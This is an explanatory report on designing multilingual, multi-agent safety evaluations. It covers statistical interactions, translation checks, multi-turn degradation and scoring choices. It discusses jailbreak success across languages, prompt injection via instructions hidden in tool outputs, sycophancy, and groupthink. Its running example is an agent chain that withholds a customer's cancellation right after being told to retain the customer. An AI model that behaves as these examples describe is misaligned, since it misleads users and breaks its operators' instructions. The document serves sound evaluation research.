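# How language and interaction format affect alignment failures in multi-agent AI systems

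## Why tests in one language and with one prompt can miss failures

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language models that read and answer each other's messages or act in a shared environment. Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025), in *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, list uses for such groups, including scientific discovery, medical diagnosis, collaborative assistants and simulated societies for social science. Language models are usually tested for safety much more narrowly, by scoring one answer to an English prompt. Models that do well on that test can still behave badly when they work in another language, over many turns or with each other.

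A mobile phone company in Japan might use three agents for customer service. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools, which acts or speaks over several steps. One agent sorts incoming messages, another looks up the contract, and a third writes the reply. Before any conversation starts, all three receive a system prompt, the standing instructions, which the head office wrote in English. The prompt includes a safety instruction, which is text directing an agent to refuse to do harm and to protect others. In this case, the agents must tell any customer who wants to leave about the right to cancel free of charge within fourteen days. Customers and agents all write in Japanese, including in the notes the agents pass to each other.

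Suppose a customer asks to cancel on day ten and gets a reply that leaves out the free cancellation. The contract agent may have misread a Japanese date and concluded that the fourteen days were over, which would be a simple inability to do the task. Or it may have noted the right date, and the reply agent left out the free cancellation because the sorting agent had marked the case "try to keep this customer". In that case the group had the information and acted against its instructions. This is an alignment failure, meaning conduct that goes against what the developers or the instructions intend, rather than an inability to do the task. The customer gets the same e-mail either way. The two causes are especially hard to tell apart when testing in several languages, because a model that is weaker in a language also makes more simple mistakes in it.

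The team differs from the usual test setup in two ways. The first is its language condition, which is the language assigned to each text (system prompt, scenario, messages and scoring material). Here the condition is mixed, with instructions in English and conversation in Japanese, so "We tested it in Japanese" would describe it poorly. The second is its interaction format, which covers who speaks to whom, for how many turns, in what order, through which channels and with what memory. Here the format is a chain of three agents whose notes the customer never sees.

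### Two assumptions, and a table with one bad cell

A single-prompt test scores one answer to one isolated prompt. Someone who runs such a test in English and then approves the Japanese team assumes that safety in English carries over to other languages, and that safety in isolated answers carries over to conversations and groups. Both assumptions need to be tested, even though they are plausible. A model might well have learned one notion of harm that it applies in every language, and an agent that refuses a user might also refuse a fellow agent. Testing each assumption separately is not enough, because changing the language and putting agents in a group might each do little damage alone but a lot together.

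The table below uses invented figures to show how that could look. The company tries four set-ups, with 100 runs of each, where a run is one complete simulated conversation or game. It counts the runs in which a customer with a right to cancel never hears about that right.

| Invented figures: failures per 100 runs | One agent alone | Group of three agents |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 3 |
| Japanese | 3 | 24 |

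The company plans to release only the three-agent group in Japanese, which fails in 24 of every 100 runs. A tester who changes one thing at a time misses this because nobody runs that combination. The tester finds 2 failures per hundred runs with a single agent in English, 3 with a single agent in Japanese, and 3 with three agents in English. Each change adds one failure per hundred, which could easily be luck at this number of runs. From these results, the tester would naturally predict 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 failures per hundred for the Japanese group.

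Statisticians call this pattern a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. This section uses the full term because "interaction" alone could also mean agents talking to each other. In the invented figures, Japanese adds 3 − 2 = 1 failure per hundred for a lone agent and 24 − 3 = 21 for a group. The size of the statistical interaction is the difference between those effects, 21 − 1 = 20. Comparing a group with a lone agent in each language, then taking the difference, also gives 20. The effect of Japanese at this company therefore can't be given as a single number without specifying whether it is for a lone agent or a group.

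The scale of measurement matters as well. Had the four cells held 2 and 4 for the lone agent (English, then Japanese) and 6 and 12 for the group, adding up the separate effects would predict 8 failures for the Japanese group, four too few. Multiplying them would predict exactly 12, since Japanese doubles the failures and the group triples them. On that scale there is no statistical interaction at all. A claim that language and format "interact" is incomplete without the scale. (The 24 in the table is out of line on either one: multiplying would predict 4.5.)

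The remedy is to test every combination of language and interaction format, or at least the one that resembles the planned use. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, gives similar advice about language and cultural context. It recommends testing the two separately and together, because a model may do well in a language test and then fail when the same exchange depends on local idioms or authority structures. The same reasoning applies to groups of agents, but testing every combination takes many runs. Ten languages and five interaction formats make fifty combinations, and each needs enough runs to tell 3 failures from 24.

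### How well safety in English carries over

In 2023, Yong and others found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was less likely to refuse harmful requests translated into low-resource languages, which have little text for training.

Later work has extended these findings but not fully explained them. The Frontier Model Forum describes a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested the models' safeguards across five categories of harm. Protection against jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a refusal) was consistently the weakest, especially outside English. Automatic scoring by a language model also differed from human experts' judgments in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.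 The phone company's agents therefore work in a language where safeguards may be weaker and where an automatic scorer may misjudge them.

According to the Forum, the underlying model may be less safe outside English, the filters that companies place around a deployed model may miss more, or both. Nobody has settled which explanation is right, which is a reason to test the bare model and the finished product separately. The distinction matters even more in a multi-agent system, because a filter that screens only the final reply to the customer doesn't check the messages that agents send each other. The brief summarizes practice and gives no effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the claim better than any specific size.

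One reason the evidence is thin is that most researchers have studied only English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology. They selected papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, labelled by hand the languages each one studied, and excluded the 28% that turned out to be about something else. For 2024, they counted 118 papers on English alone and 35 that covered any other language. Over the whole period, almost ten times as many papers studied English as Chinese, the second most studied language.

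The reviewers describe the imbalance as growing. The gap did widen from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, but the field also grew very fast, and the English-only share has barely moved in recent years. By the reviewers' own counts, it was about 76% in 2023 and 77% in 2024. The count stops before 2025, and because it relies on a search for two words, it misses papers that mention only toxicity or jailbreaks. It probably also overstates the field's linguistic variety, since the reviewers picked conferences where they expected more of it than at the big machine-learning meetings.

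Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never name the language they studied, so the reader has to infer it from the datasets, whereas every paper on other languages names them. Papers on other languages also tend to cover many at once. For example, Afrikaans appears in only one paper, alongside roughly thirty other languages, which leaves little room to find out why a model behaves as it does in Afrikaans. The gap between English and other languages is widest for alignment and jailbreaks, the two topics that matter most for the phone company's agents. Developers did not do much better than academics. Of 24 top-ranking models with a published system report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

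Yong and colleagues also give a real example of an average that hides a poor result in one language. They took published harmlessness scores for several models in ten languages and added a column for each model's score in its worst language. Vicuna, an early open model, scored 94.0 in English and averaged 69.3, but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had the best average, 85.6, but its lowest score was 62.6, while Google's PaLM-2 averaged 82.2 and never fell below 70.1. Which of those two is "safer" depends on whether the tester uses the average or the minimum. The models are long out of date and their scores are no guide to current ones, but the average hides variation in the same way in the invented table, where the four cells average 8 failures per hundred and none is close to 8.

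### Judging the agent, the exchange or the group

Lee and colleagues, citing work by Erisken and others, warn that ethical evaluations of isolated models may not transfer to groups of them. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments of its own, so it can support little more than that possibility. Testers can make more immediate use of its scheme for deciding what to examine, which has three levels at which to measure conduct.

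At the agent level, the tester examines what each model does and, with access, its internals. For the phone company, that means checking whether the reply agent left out the right to cancel. At the exchange level, the tester reads the messages between agents and examines how one shapes the next, such as how the other two agents went along with the sorting agent's "try to keep this customer". At the group level, the tester measures the overall result, which here is that 24 in 100 customers never learned of their right, whichever agent was responsible.

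A multi-agent system can pass a test at one level and fail at another. Every note in the chain could be polite and accurate, and the customer could still end up uninformed because each agent assumed another would give the warning. Conversely, one agent could propose something improper, a second could object, and the customer could get a correct reply. A tester who scores single messages would record a failure in that case, while a tester who scores outcomes would not. Both would be right about what they measured, so a test report needs to state which level it scored for readers to interpret its results.

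Lee and colleagues describe two patterns that are hard to detect from one agent's individual answers. In what they call toxic agreement, agents copy and amplify each other's harmful content. In groupthink, pressure to conform produces a consensus that goes against the evidence. They cite work by Weng, Chen and Wang, who found that language models suppress dissent even when the individual agents would have decided better alone. A scorer who searches a transcript for harmful words can find toxic agreement, but will miss groupthink if the only sign of it is an objection that no agent raised.

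Lee and colleagues also concede that behavioural tests alone often cannot separate a flaw in one agent from an effect of the group. Their answer is to trace the computations inside the models, which requires access to the models' weights. An outside tester without that access can still compare the same agent alone and in a group, in more than one language, as the table requires. Fukui attempted to vary language within the group half of that table by simulating agent groups in sixteen languages.

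### The New Delhi commitments

Governments and companies have taken up the language part of this problem. On 19 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, India's technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) lists the signatories as Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and several Indian developers, including Sarvam. One commitment concerns statistics on how people use AI. The other commits companies to evaluate multilingual capabilities "on a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and to work with local partners on evaluations for under-represented languages. Companies can choose which tools, benchmarks and AI systems to use.

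The whole framework is voluntary. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, mentions an expectation that companies will report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome the evaluation pledge as "clear, albeit nonbinding" but worry that it could become box-checking. They cite a Microsoft Research mapping that found that many languages with millions of users appear in only one benchmark and that many multilingual evaluations do not fit the setting where people will use the system. If a model will answer questions about reproductive health in Tagalog, they argue, testers should ask it those questions, with Philippine social circumstances in mind, instead of testing its Tagalog in general.

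The passages of the commitments quoted in The Indian Express and in Mint's *AI Summit* (2026) do not mention agents. Vaishnaw did not mention them in his speech either, according to the transcript in Digital Watch Observatory's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). The phrase "AI systems" could include a team of agents, but each company decides which systems to evaluate. The quoted wording also covers performance and "high-quality experiences" for users but does not explicitly mention safety. A signatory could therefore meet the commitment as quoted by giving a chatbot single prompts in Hindi and scoring the quality of its answers.

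## Choosing which texts change language

The phone company wants to test its three agents "in Japanese" before release. A multi-agent test contains at least six kinds of text, and each can be in a different language, so the tester has to decide which ones to put in Japanese.

### The texts that have a language

| Text | At the phone company | What changing its language alone tests |
|---|---|---|
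| System prompt, including the safety instruction | The order to mention free cancellation | Whether agents follow the same instruction equally well in another language |
| Persona, the character an agent plays | "You are a senior adviser on the customer desk" | Whether the role brings different expectations, for example about deference |
| Scenario events | The customer's e-mail | Whether agents understand and handle the same request equally well |
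| Agents' messages | The notes between the three agents | Whether agents warn, object or give in differently when they use another language with each other |
| Tool outputs | The contract record from the database | Whether agents still read the facts correctly |
| Scoring material | The scorer's rubric or list of warning words | Whether the score changes when the conduct stays the same |

The tester can directly set the language of most of these texts, but the agents write their own messages, and an agent told to answer in Japanese may still drift into English. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift in single agents working in English and eight other languages. One model answered in the language of the task 99–100% of the time. The other did so at most 98% of the time, and only about 50% of the time in Telugu, so its Telugu score partly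 measures its performance in another language, most likely English.

Testers should therefore report what share of the messages were in the assigned language. This is a manipulation check, a test of whether the experimenter's change had its intended immediate effect. Testers should not delete the runs that drifted from the assigned language, because those may be the runs in which the model struggled most. It is safer to report the results both with and without them.

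A tool contains several texts: its name, the names of its inputs, a description that the model reads, and its output. The national teams in the exercise agreed to follow local programming habits as far as possible. The Farsi team translated the contents but kept tool names and descriptions in English, because Farsi-speaking programmers seldom write those parts in Farsi. The "Farsi" test therefore contained a fair amount of English, much as a real Farsi system would.

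Scoring material is the easiest text to test in another language because the agents never see it. The tester can score the same stored transcripts with an English rubric and then a Japanese one, and any difference in scores beyond the scorer's ordinary inconsistency comes from the change of rubric. Keyword lists need more care than rubrics because the words that signal a warning differ between languages.

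### Three designs and the systems they resemble

The simplest design puts every text in one language, as a Japanese company might if it wrote its own prompts and served customers at home. Comparing an all-Japanese system with an all-English one shows how much worse the Japanese system is, but not which text made it worse. Seah and colleagues came close to this design, since they machine-translated the system prompts and the judges' instructions along with the tasks.

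Another design keeps the instructions in English and changes the language of the conversation, as at the phone company, where head office wrote one system prompt for every country. Experimenters like this design because the safety instruction stays the same, so a bad translation of it can't explain differences in the results. Fukui, for example, kept the safety instruction in English for conversations in every language. But the instructions and the conversation are in the same language only when the conversation is in English, so comparing English with Japanese changes both the conversation's language and whether it matches the instructions.

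Agents can also speak different languages to each other. A German manufacturer's purchasing agent might negotiate with a Korean supplier's sales agent, each writing in its owner's language. If the buyer always writes German and the seller always writes Korean, the tester can't tell the effect of Korean from the effect of being the seller. The tester needs to swap the languages between the roles and also run one group entirely in German and one in Korean. It also matters whether the agents read each other's messages directly or through a translating agent, because the translator can also omit a warning.

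### Isolating a mismatch between instructions and conversation

Suppose the phone company suspects that its agents neglect English instructions when they work in Japanese. It can write the instructions in English or Japanese, have the agents work in either language, and run each of the four combinations 100 times. The figures are again invented.

| Invented figures: failures per 100 runs | Conversation in English | Conversation in Japanese |
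|---|---|---|
| Instructions in English | 3 | 19 |
| Instructions in Japanese | 15 | 11 |

In the top row, where the instructions are in English, failures rise from 3 to 19 when the conversation moves into Japanese. This rise may come from the language mismatch, or agents may do worse in Japanese conversations whatever language their instructions are in. The right-hand column removes that second explanation by keeping the conversation in Japanese, and English instructions still produce 19 − 11 = 8 more failures than Japanese ones. But this comparison changes the wording of the instructions, and the Japanese version may be clearer or vaguer than the English one.

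To isolate the mismatch, the tester takes the average of the two mismatched cells and subtracts the average of the two matched cells:

(19 + 15)/2 − (3 + 11)/2 = 17 − 7 = 10 failures per hundred.

English and Japanese each appear once as the instruction language and once as the conversation language on each side of the subtraction, so any general effect of either language cancels out. The difference is half the statistical interaction, which is (19 − 3) − (11 − 15) = 20.

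In the same table, moving the conversation into Japanese adds 15 − 9 = 6 failures on average, and moving the instructions into Japanese adds 13 − 11 = 2. The jump of 16 in the top row therefore consists of 6 for the Japanese conversation and 10 for the mismatch. The gap of 8 in the right-hand column is the 10 for the mismatch minus the 2 that Japanese instructions add.

With 100 runs in each cell, the 95% confidence interval for the mismatch runs from about 4 to 16. With 25 runs in each, it would include zero. Few companies would deploy the bottom-left combination, Japanese instructions for an English conversation, but the calculation requires it. Drift is also likely in this cell, since Japanese instructions may lead the agents to write to each other in Japanese.

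The calculation shows that a mismatch matters, but not why. The agents might give less weight to an instruction in a foreign language, or fail to connect the English phrase "cancel free of charge" with the term a Japanese customer uses. A company that only has to decide whether to translate its system prompt doesn't need to know the reason. It can run just the conditions in the right-hand column and, based on these figures, would translate the prompt.

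### Translating the material or writing it afresh

An advantage of translated tasks is that each one has a counterpart in the other language. The Korean team in the exercise compared human verdicts on 239 such pairs. The verdict was the same in both languages for 180. Of the other 59, 50 passed in English and failed in Korean, and 9 did the reverse. If language made no difference, those 59 would split about evenly, so the pairing gives much stronger evidence than two separate percentages would. Pairing can't rule out that some of the 50 failed because of a poor translation.

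Translating English texts can't supply problems that don't exist in English. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fraud around *jeonse*, the large lump-sum deposit that many Korean tenants pay in place of rent. The benchmark pairs ten countries with one language each. For attacks on a model's safeguards, it has 25 types of harm common to all the countries and 25 specific to each one. A language model with web search drafted the material in the local language, and two native speakers per country picked the best, so "native" here means that local people selected the prompts rather than wrote them.

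Native material is harder to compare across languages. If a model does worse on the Korean prompts than on the American ones, it may be weaker in Korean, or the Korean prompts may just be harder. A tester can use a core set of translated prompts to compare languages, add native scenarios to test for local problems, and report the two scores separately.

#### Checking the translation

In back-translation, a second translator who has not seen the original turns the translated text back into the source language, and the tester compares the two versions. This catches omissions and reversed meanings, even if the tester can't read the target language. However, a stiff word-for-word translation often looks perfect when translated back. Differences in politeness also disappear, because several Japanese ways of addressing someone all become "you" in English.

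A native speaker needs to read the translated text independently of the original. The Farsi team ran its material through Microsoft's Bing Translator, then had one native speaker correct the output and another review it. The Singaporean team's Hindi translations still needed a lot of human correction after several rounds of improving the machine translation prompts.

In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked two bilingual volunteers per language to judge whether the machine translations kept the meaning and sensitivity of the English. The two volunteers gave the same verdict about 90% of the time. This figure measures agreement between the volunteers, not the share of good translations, because it includes translations that both rejected.

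Translated prompts should be checked separately for politeness. Seah and colleagues report that the models adapted the formality of their Korean to the phrasing of the prompt. A translator who turns a casual English request into formal Korean therefore changes the tone as well as the language. This could affect the outcome in a group of agents, because an agent that addresses another as its superior may be slower to object.

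The tester can decide in advance which persona ranks above which and tell the translator. A better check is to write casual and formal versions of the same Japanese scenario. If failures differ as much between those two versions as between Japanese and English, the apparent effect of language may be an effect of tone.

#### A translation that changes the task

Suppose the translator renders a customer's name as 佐藤 in the e-mail but leaves it as "Sato" in the contract database. The contract agent searches for 佐藤 and finds nothing, so the reply agent asks the customer for a contract number and never mentions free cancellation. The tester records a failure to inform, although the cause is mismatched spelling rather than dishonesty towards the customer. In English, the search works and the customer gets the information.

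In Seah and colleagues' study, tools occasionally failed because some names and values had been changed in the task but not in the corresponding tool. In one Hindi task, an agent translated the Hindi names into English and failed, while another left them alone and succeeded. A simple precaution is to run each scenario's tool calls by script in every language before testing any model, to check that the task is possible.

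#### What the official guidance covers

The network finished its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), in July 2026. Its most relevant recommendations are to make the test resemble the conditions of use and to check a judge model's verdicts against human judgments on a representative sample, but it gives no specific advice on test language or translation. For the phone company, following these recommendations would mean keeping the English system prompt in the test and asking Japanese speakers to check a sample of the Japanese verdicts.

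The network also advises using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders throughout a comparison, but it doesn't say whether a translated rubric counts as the same one. The document doesn't cover tests of agents or of how a model tends to behave, so it isn't meant for a study like the phone company's.

The network had already agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them, as UK AISI, its British member, reported in the February 2026 post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network will give particular attention to agents in its next best practices, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

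### Results from single models and single agents

Recent tests in many languages mostly find weaker safety outside English, with plenty of exceptions.

#### Agreeing with the user in 38 languages

Shah and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's opinion whether or not it is right. They tested six small open models (7 to 24 billion parameters) on 4,950 prompts in each of 38 languages. For each prompt, the researchers prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that declined or disagreed, rather than having the models write their own. They calculated the average log-probability that a model assigned to the tokens (word pieces) of each reply, and counted the model as sycophantic on that prompt if the agreeing reply scored higher.

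All six models were more sycophantic in the five languages that are almost absent from their instruction training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in 19 languages with plenty of data. The rate rose from 24.1% to 35.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 28.0% to 57.2% for Mistral 7B, and from 20.5% to 56.8% for Sarvam-M, an Indian model. In a middle group of 14 languages that includes Hindi and Tamil, Sarvam-M's rate was 19.5%, which suggests that targeted training helps. The rise was no smaller on dangerous topics, such as illegal activities, than on neutral ones (19.8 versus 18.2 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B).

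Shah and colleagues chose this method so that poor grammar couldn't distort the results. But a model that understood no Khmer and picked between the replies at random would score about 50%. The six models' averages for the five rarest languages lie between 35% and 57%, so much of the rise could reflect guessing rather than sycophancy.

A habitual preference for one style of reply might explain the rates above 70% that several models reached on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which guessing alone doesn't explain. Researchers could test this by adding pairs in which one reply is plainly false and the user has expressed no opinion. If a model does no better than chance on those pairs, it has trouble understanding the language.

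#### Attacks and customs in ten countries

Choi and colleagues tested 37 models on 5,500 prompts and scored attacks and cultural awareness separately. Among the ten leading international models, the attack success rate, which includes partial or indirect help, averaged 34.5% on the American prompts, 47.9% on the Japanese and 57.0% on the Arabic ones for the United Arab Emirates. Rates varied far more between models than between countries, from 2.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3. Some models went against the trend, including Llama 4 Maverick, on which 94.0% of the American attacks succeeded but only 68.7% of the Emirati ones. The researchers kept only attacks that had already worked on another model, so the figures compare models under attack and don't estimate how often ordinary use goes wrong.

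The cultural part tests whether a model notices a local problem that nobody has asked about, such as a plan to thank someone in France with chrysanthemums, which stand for death there. The ten models recognized the problem 83.2% of the time when the prompt was a short question about the plan itself, but only 49.9% of the time when the plan was a detail in a larger task. Agents mostly work on larger tasks, so testing them with short questions would probably overstate how often they notice such problems.

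Because the benchmark has only one language per country, a low score for India could reflect difficulty with Hindi or with Indian customs. To help separate the two, the researchers changed the language of the prompts. The models identified more cultural problems in English than in the local language when that language was non-European, and fewer when it was European. At least part of the weakness outside Europe therefore seems to come from the language itself, since the models have some of the cultural knowledge but fail to use it in the local language.

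Choi and colleagues also measured how often models gave irrelevant or incoherent answers, which count as safe in an attack success rate. Among seven country-specific models with attack success rates below 35%, four gave such answers more often than proper refusals.

#### Agents in nine languages

In the network's mid-2025 exercise, two unnamed models worked as single agents on 156 tasks per language involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The larger model passed between about 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between about 14% and 35%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the larger model. The smaller one passed 35% in French and 24% in English.

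Each model ran each task only once, and a pass rate near 50% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The English baseline is also uncertain, since the national teams' chapters report different English pass rates for the larger model, from 57.1% to about 60%.

The Japanese team's results for one of the models show how much the scorer matters.

| Tasks passed by one model | English, human scorers | Japanese, human scorers | English, judge model | Japanese, judge model |
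|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request (93 tasks) | 49% | 44% | 66% | 58% |
| Harmless request with a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output (38 tasks) | 66% | 58% | 26% | 29% |
| Harmless request with a risk of mishandling (25 tasks) | 68% | 72% | 68% | 83% |

On hidden instructions, the human scorers rated the agent eight percentage points less safe in Japanese than in English, while the judge model rated it three points safer. Both differences are small, amounting to three tasks and one task out of 38. The scores differed more within each language, where the judge model marked as unsafe most of the tasks that the humans passed. Relying on the judge model would therefore have made the agent look much less safe than the humans found it, and safer in Japanese than in English.

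In one case in the Farsi study, the models' poor ability looked like safety. When the user was harmless, both models did better in Farsi than in English, even if a tool's output contained a malicious instruction. But tool calls also failed much more often in Farsi, and agents that started a harmful task often finished it in English but only partly completed it in Farsi.

The scoring rules made this harder to see. A failed tool call could count as a pass on a task with a hidden instruction, because the attack didn't succeed, but counted as a failure on a harmless task. The team concluded that the models were less capable in Farsi rather than safer, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

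## Choosing the form of interaction

The multilingual tests described so far used one model answering a prompt or one agent working alone. In the phone company's team of three, by contrast, information arrives over several messages, agents read each other's opinions, and each agent does only part of the job. If the team fails more often than a lone agent, the company won't know which of these differences to change.

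### Five formats, one change at a time

A tester can find out by starting from a single prompt and adding one feature at a time.

| Format | What it adds | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Nothing (the baseline) | None |
| Several turns with one agent | The agent's own earlier replies, which it may stick to | The same facts in one prompt or over several turns |
| Two agents | Another agent's opinion | The same sentence as a colleague's message or as a line in the file |
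| A group of equals | Several opinions, and others who could speak up instead | The same view from one colleague or from several |
| A group with a manager | Divided work, so that perhaps nobody sees the whole case | The full case for every agent or only each agent's part |

The phone company's chain most resembles the last format, because the sorting agent influences how the other agents interpret a case. The company needs to run the whole chain in both English and Japanese.

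### The same information over several turns

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared giving models a task in one prompt with giving it over several turns. The tasks were unrelated to safety and included programming, database queries and arithmetic. They split 600 benchmark instructions into pieces, and a model playing the user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and later mentions how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt. The experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

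Average scores were 39% lower when models received an instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they received the original in a single prompt. Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, so the researchers tested the effect of the wording alone by putting all the pieces into one prompt as a bulleted list. The models then reached 95.1% of their original score, so most of the loss comes from spreading the information over several turns.

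The models also became much less consistent. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th percentile). Good runs scored only 16% lower in conversation than with a single prompt, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. In a further test on two models, a gap of around 30 points remained even when the randomness of word choice was set to zero. A tester who runs each conversation only once may therefore get a good or bad result by chance.

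For the same two models, the researchers also tried a version in which the user restates everything in a final message.

| Average score on four tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Pieces over several turns, then all restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All pieces in one prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |

In the second and third rows, the last message contains the same information. The only major difference is the conversation before it, which costs GPT-4o-mini 84.4 − 66.5 = 17.9 points and GPT-4o 14.3. Restating the facts recovers about half of the loss, and the rest remains as long as the model can still see the earlier conversation. (The restatement also gives the model an extra attempt, so it may deserve a little less credit than that.)

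Laban and Hayashi attribute the loss to models guessing at missing details, giving a complete answer too early and then building on it. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead attribute it to a gap between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean, and report a method that reduces the loss. On either account, an agent at the phone company could handle a case well when given all the details at once and badly when the customer explains them bit by bit. For instance, it might assume in its first reply that the fourteen days are over and stick to that after the customer gives the date.

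### The collapse test

A tester can also take a conversation that failed, put all its information into one prompt and run the model again. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used this collapse test in *TurnFlow* to diagnose individual failures. Laban and Hayashi had earlier used the same idea in their bulleted list, to check their rewording of a whole benchmark.

TurnFlow is a benchmark of 490 scenarios in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies, and the model's final answer has to account for everything the user has said. In one scenario, the owner of a bakery with two part-time employees plans a modest partnership with a coffee shop. Over several turns, the plan grows to include daily 6 a.m. deliveries, a staffed counter, catering and subscription boxes. The owner then asks for a rollout schedule. To pass, the model has to point out that the bakery can't manage all this.

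Nine models passed between 42.9% and 59.6% of the scenarios. They tracked changing requirements well (87–96%) but passed only about a quarter of the scenarios in which they should have stopped the user, as in the bakery case. Most of TurnFlow tests ability rather than safety, but failing to stop the user resembles the sycophancy that Shah and colleagues measured with single prompts.

For the collapse test, Chen and colleagues took 320 cases from four models that consistently failed in conversation, spread evenly over five scenario types. For each case, they copied the user's facts, constraints and final question into one prompt. As a calibration, they did the same with 342 cases that consistently passed. They used the original scenarios, some of which they have since replaced.

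| Type of scenario | Failures that passed as one prompt | Passes that still passed as one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements change along the way | 81.2% | 91.0% |
| Several constraints must hold together | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| A hard rule overrides a preference | 54.7% | 73.0% |
| Requests outgrow the user's means | 34.4% | 55.0% |
| The user carries out a plan that needs rethinking | 1.6% | 13.6% |

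Half of all the failures recovered, but the results varied widely. The right-hand column shows how many passes survived the collapse, which indicates how much damage the collapse itself does. If it were harmless, the figure would be close to 100%. The top two rows are near that level, and their failures recovered almost as often as their passes survived. The models could evidently meet most of those requirements, but something about the conversation interfered.

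The bottom row is much harder to interpret. With the collapsed prompt, only 1 of the 64 failures became a pass, and only 3 of the 22 passes still passed. Chen and colleagues conclude that rethinking a plan is difficult however the information arrives. The conversation may instead have helped in the cases that passed. In one of them, the model stops the user by referring to problems it had raised a few turns earlier. The collapsed prompt contains only what the user said, so it omits those warnings. Chen and colleagues describe the passing cases as "largely unaffected" by the collapse, which is fair for the top two rows but not for the bottom two.

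#### What a recovery proves

A recovery shows that the model can meet the requirements when it sees them together, but it doesn't show what went wrong in the conversation, because the collapse removes the model's earlier replies, shortens the text and puts conflicting facts side by side at once. Laban and Hayashi's restatement helps because it gathers the facts in one message but leaves the earlier replies in place. The tester should also rerun the original conversation as often as the collapsed prompt, since a case chosen because it failed may pass the next time by chance.

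When testing a group of agents, the tester has to decide which information to include in the prompt. Suppose the phone company turns a failed run into a single prompt for the reply agent. One version could contain only the customer's messages and the contract record, while another could also include the other agents' notes. If the reply agent mentions free cancellation in the first version but not in the second, the notes probably caused the failure. Each text should stay in its original language, because translating it would change the language and the format at the same time.

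#### Borrowed conversations

Chen and colleagues also changed the conversation history but kept the final question the same. They picked scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, and gave the failing model the passing model's conversation up to the final question. The failing model then passed in 62.5% of cases. When passing models received a failing model's conversation, 60.4% of them failed. The verdict never changed when a model received its own conversation from an earlier run.

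The result therefore depends heavily on the conversation history. If the phone company tries to save money by translating its English transcripts and having the agents write only the last reply in Japanese, it will partly measure how they behaved in English. Testers need to run the whole conversation separately in each language.

### From one partner to a group

A second agent adds another opinion, but also more text and another attempt at the problem. The phone company can test these effects separately. To test whether the apparent author matters, it can show the reply agent the same sentence, "try to keep this customer", as the agent's own earlier note, as a message from the sorting agent, and as a line in the customer's file. To control for the extra attempt, it can have a single agent draft, review and rewrite a reply, using as many model calls as the pair does. Experimenters can also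 let two agents act in the same environment with or without messages, as in the strategic games discussed in the next section.

In a group of equals, an agent may give in to a majority or leave an unpleasant task to someone else. A tester can separate the two by scripting the other agents' messages. To test for conformity, the tester has one scripted colleague approve a reply that omits free cancellation, then has three approve it, and sees whether the agent objects less often. To test for shared responsibility, the tester keeps the messages the same and varies only whether the agent believes somebody will check the reply afterwards. Scripted colleagues don't react as real agents would, so these runs should supplement runs of the full group rather than replace them.

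Adding a manager gives one agent authority and also divides the work. To test the effect of authority alone, the tester can call one agent the manager but let every agent see the whole case. To test the effect of dividing the work, the tester can keep the manager and vary what the other agents see. Suppose the phone company's group failed in 24 of 100 runs when each agent saw only its own part, and in 9 of 100 when all three saw everything (invented figures). Most of the 24 failures would then come from dividing the work.

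### AI organizations against single agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared AI organizations with single agents on twelve business tasks. They define an AI organization as a group of agents that have different roles, write to each other and work towards a common goal. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the main results are for one of its models, Claude Opus 4.1.

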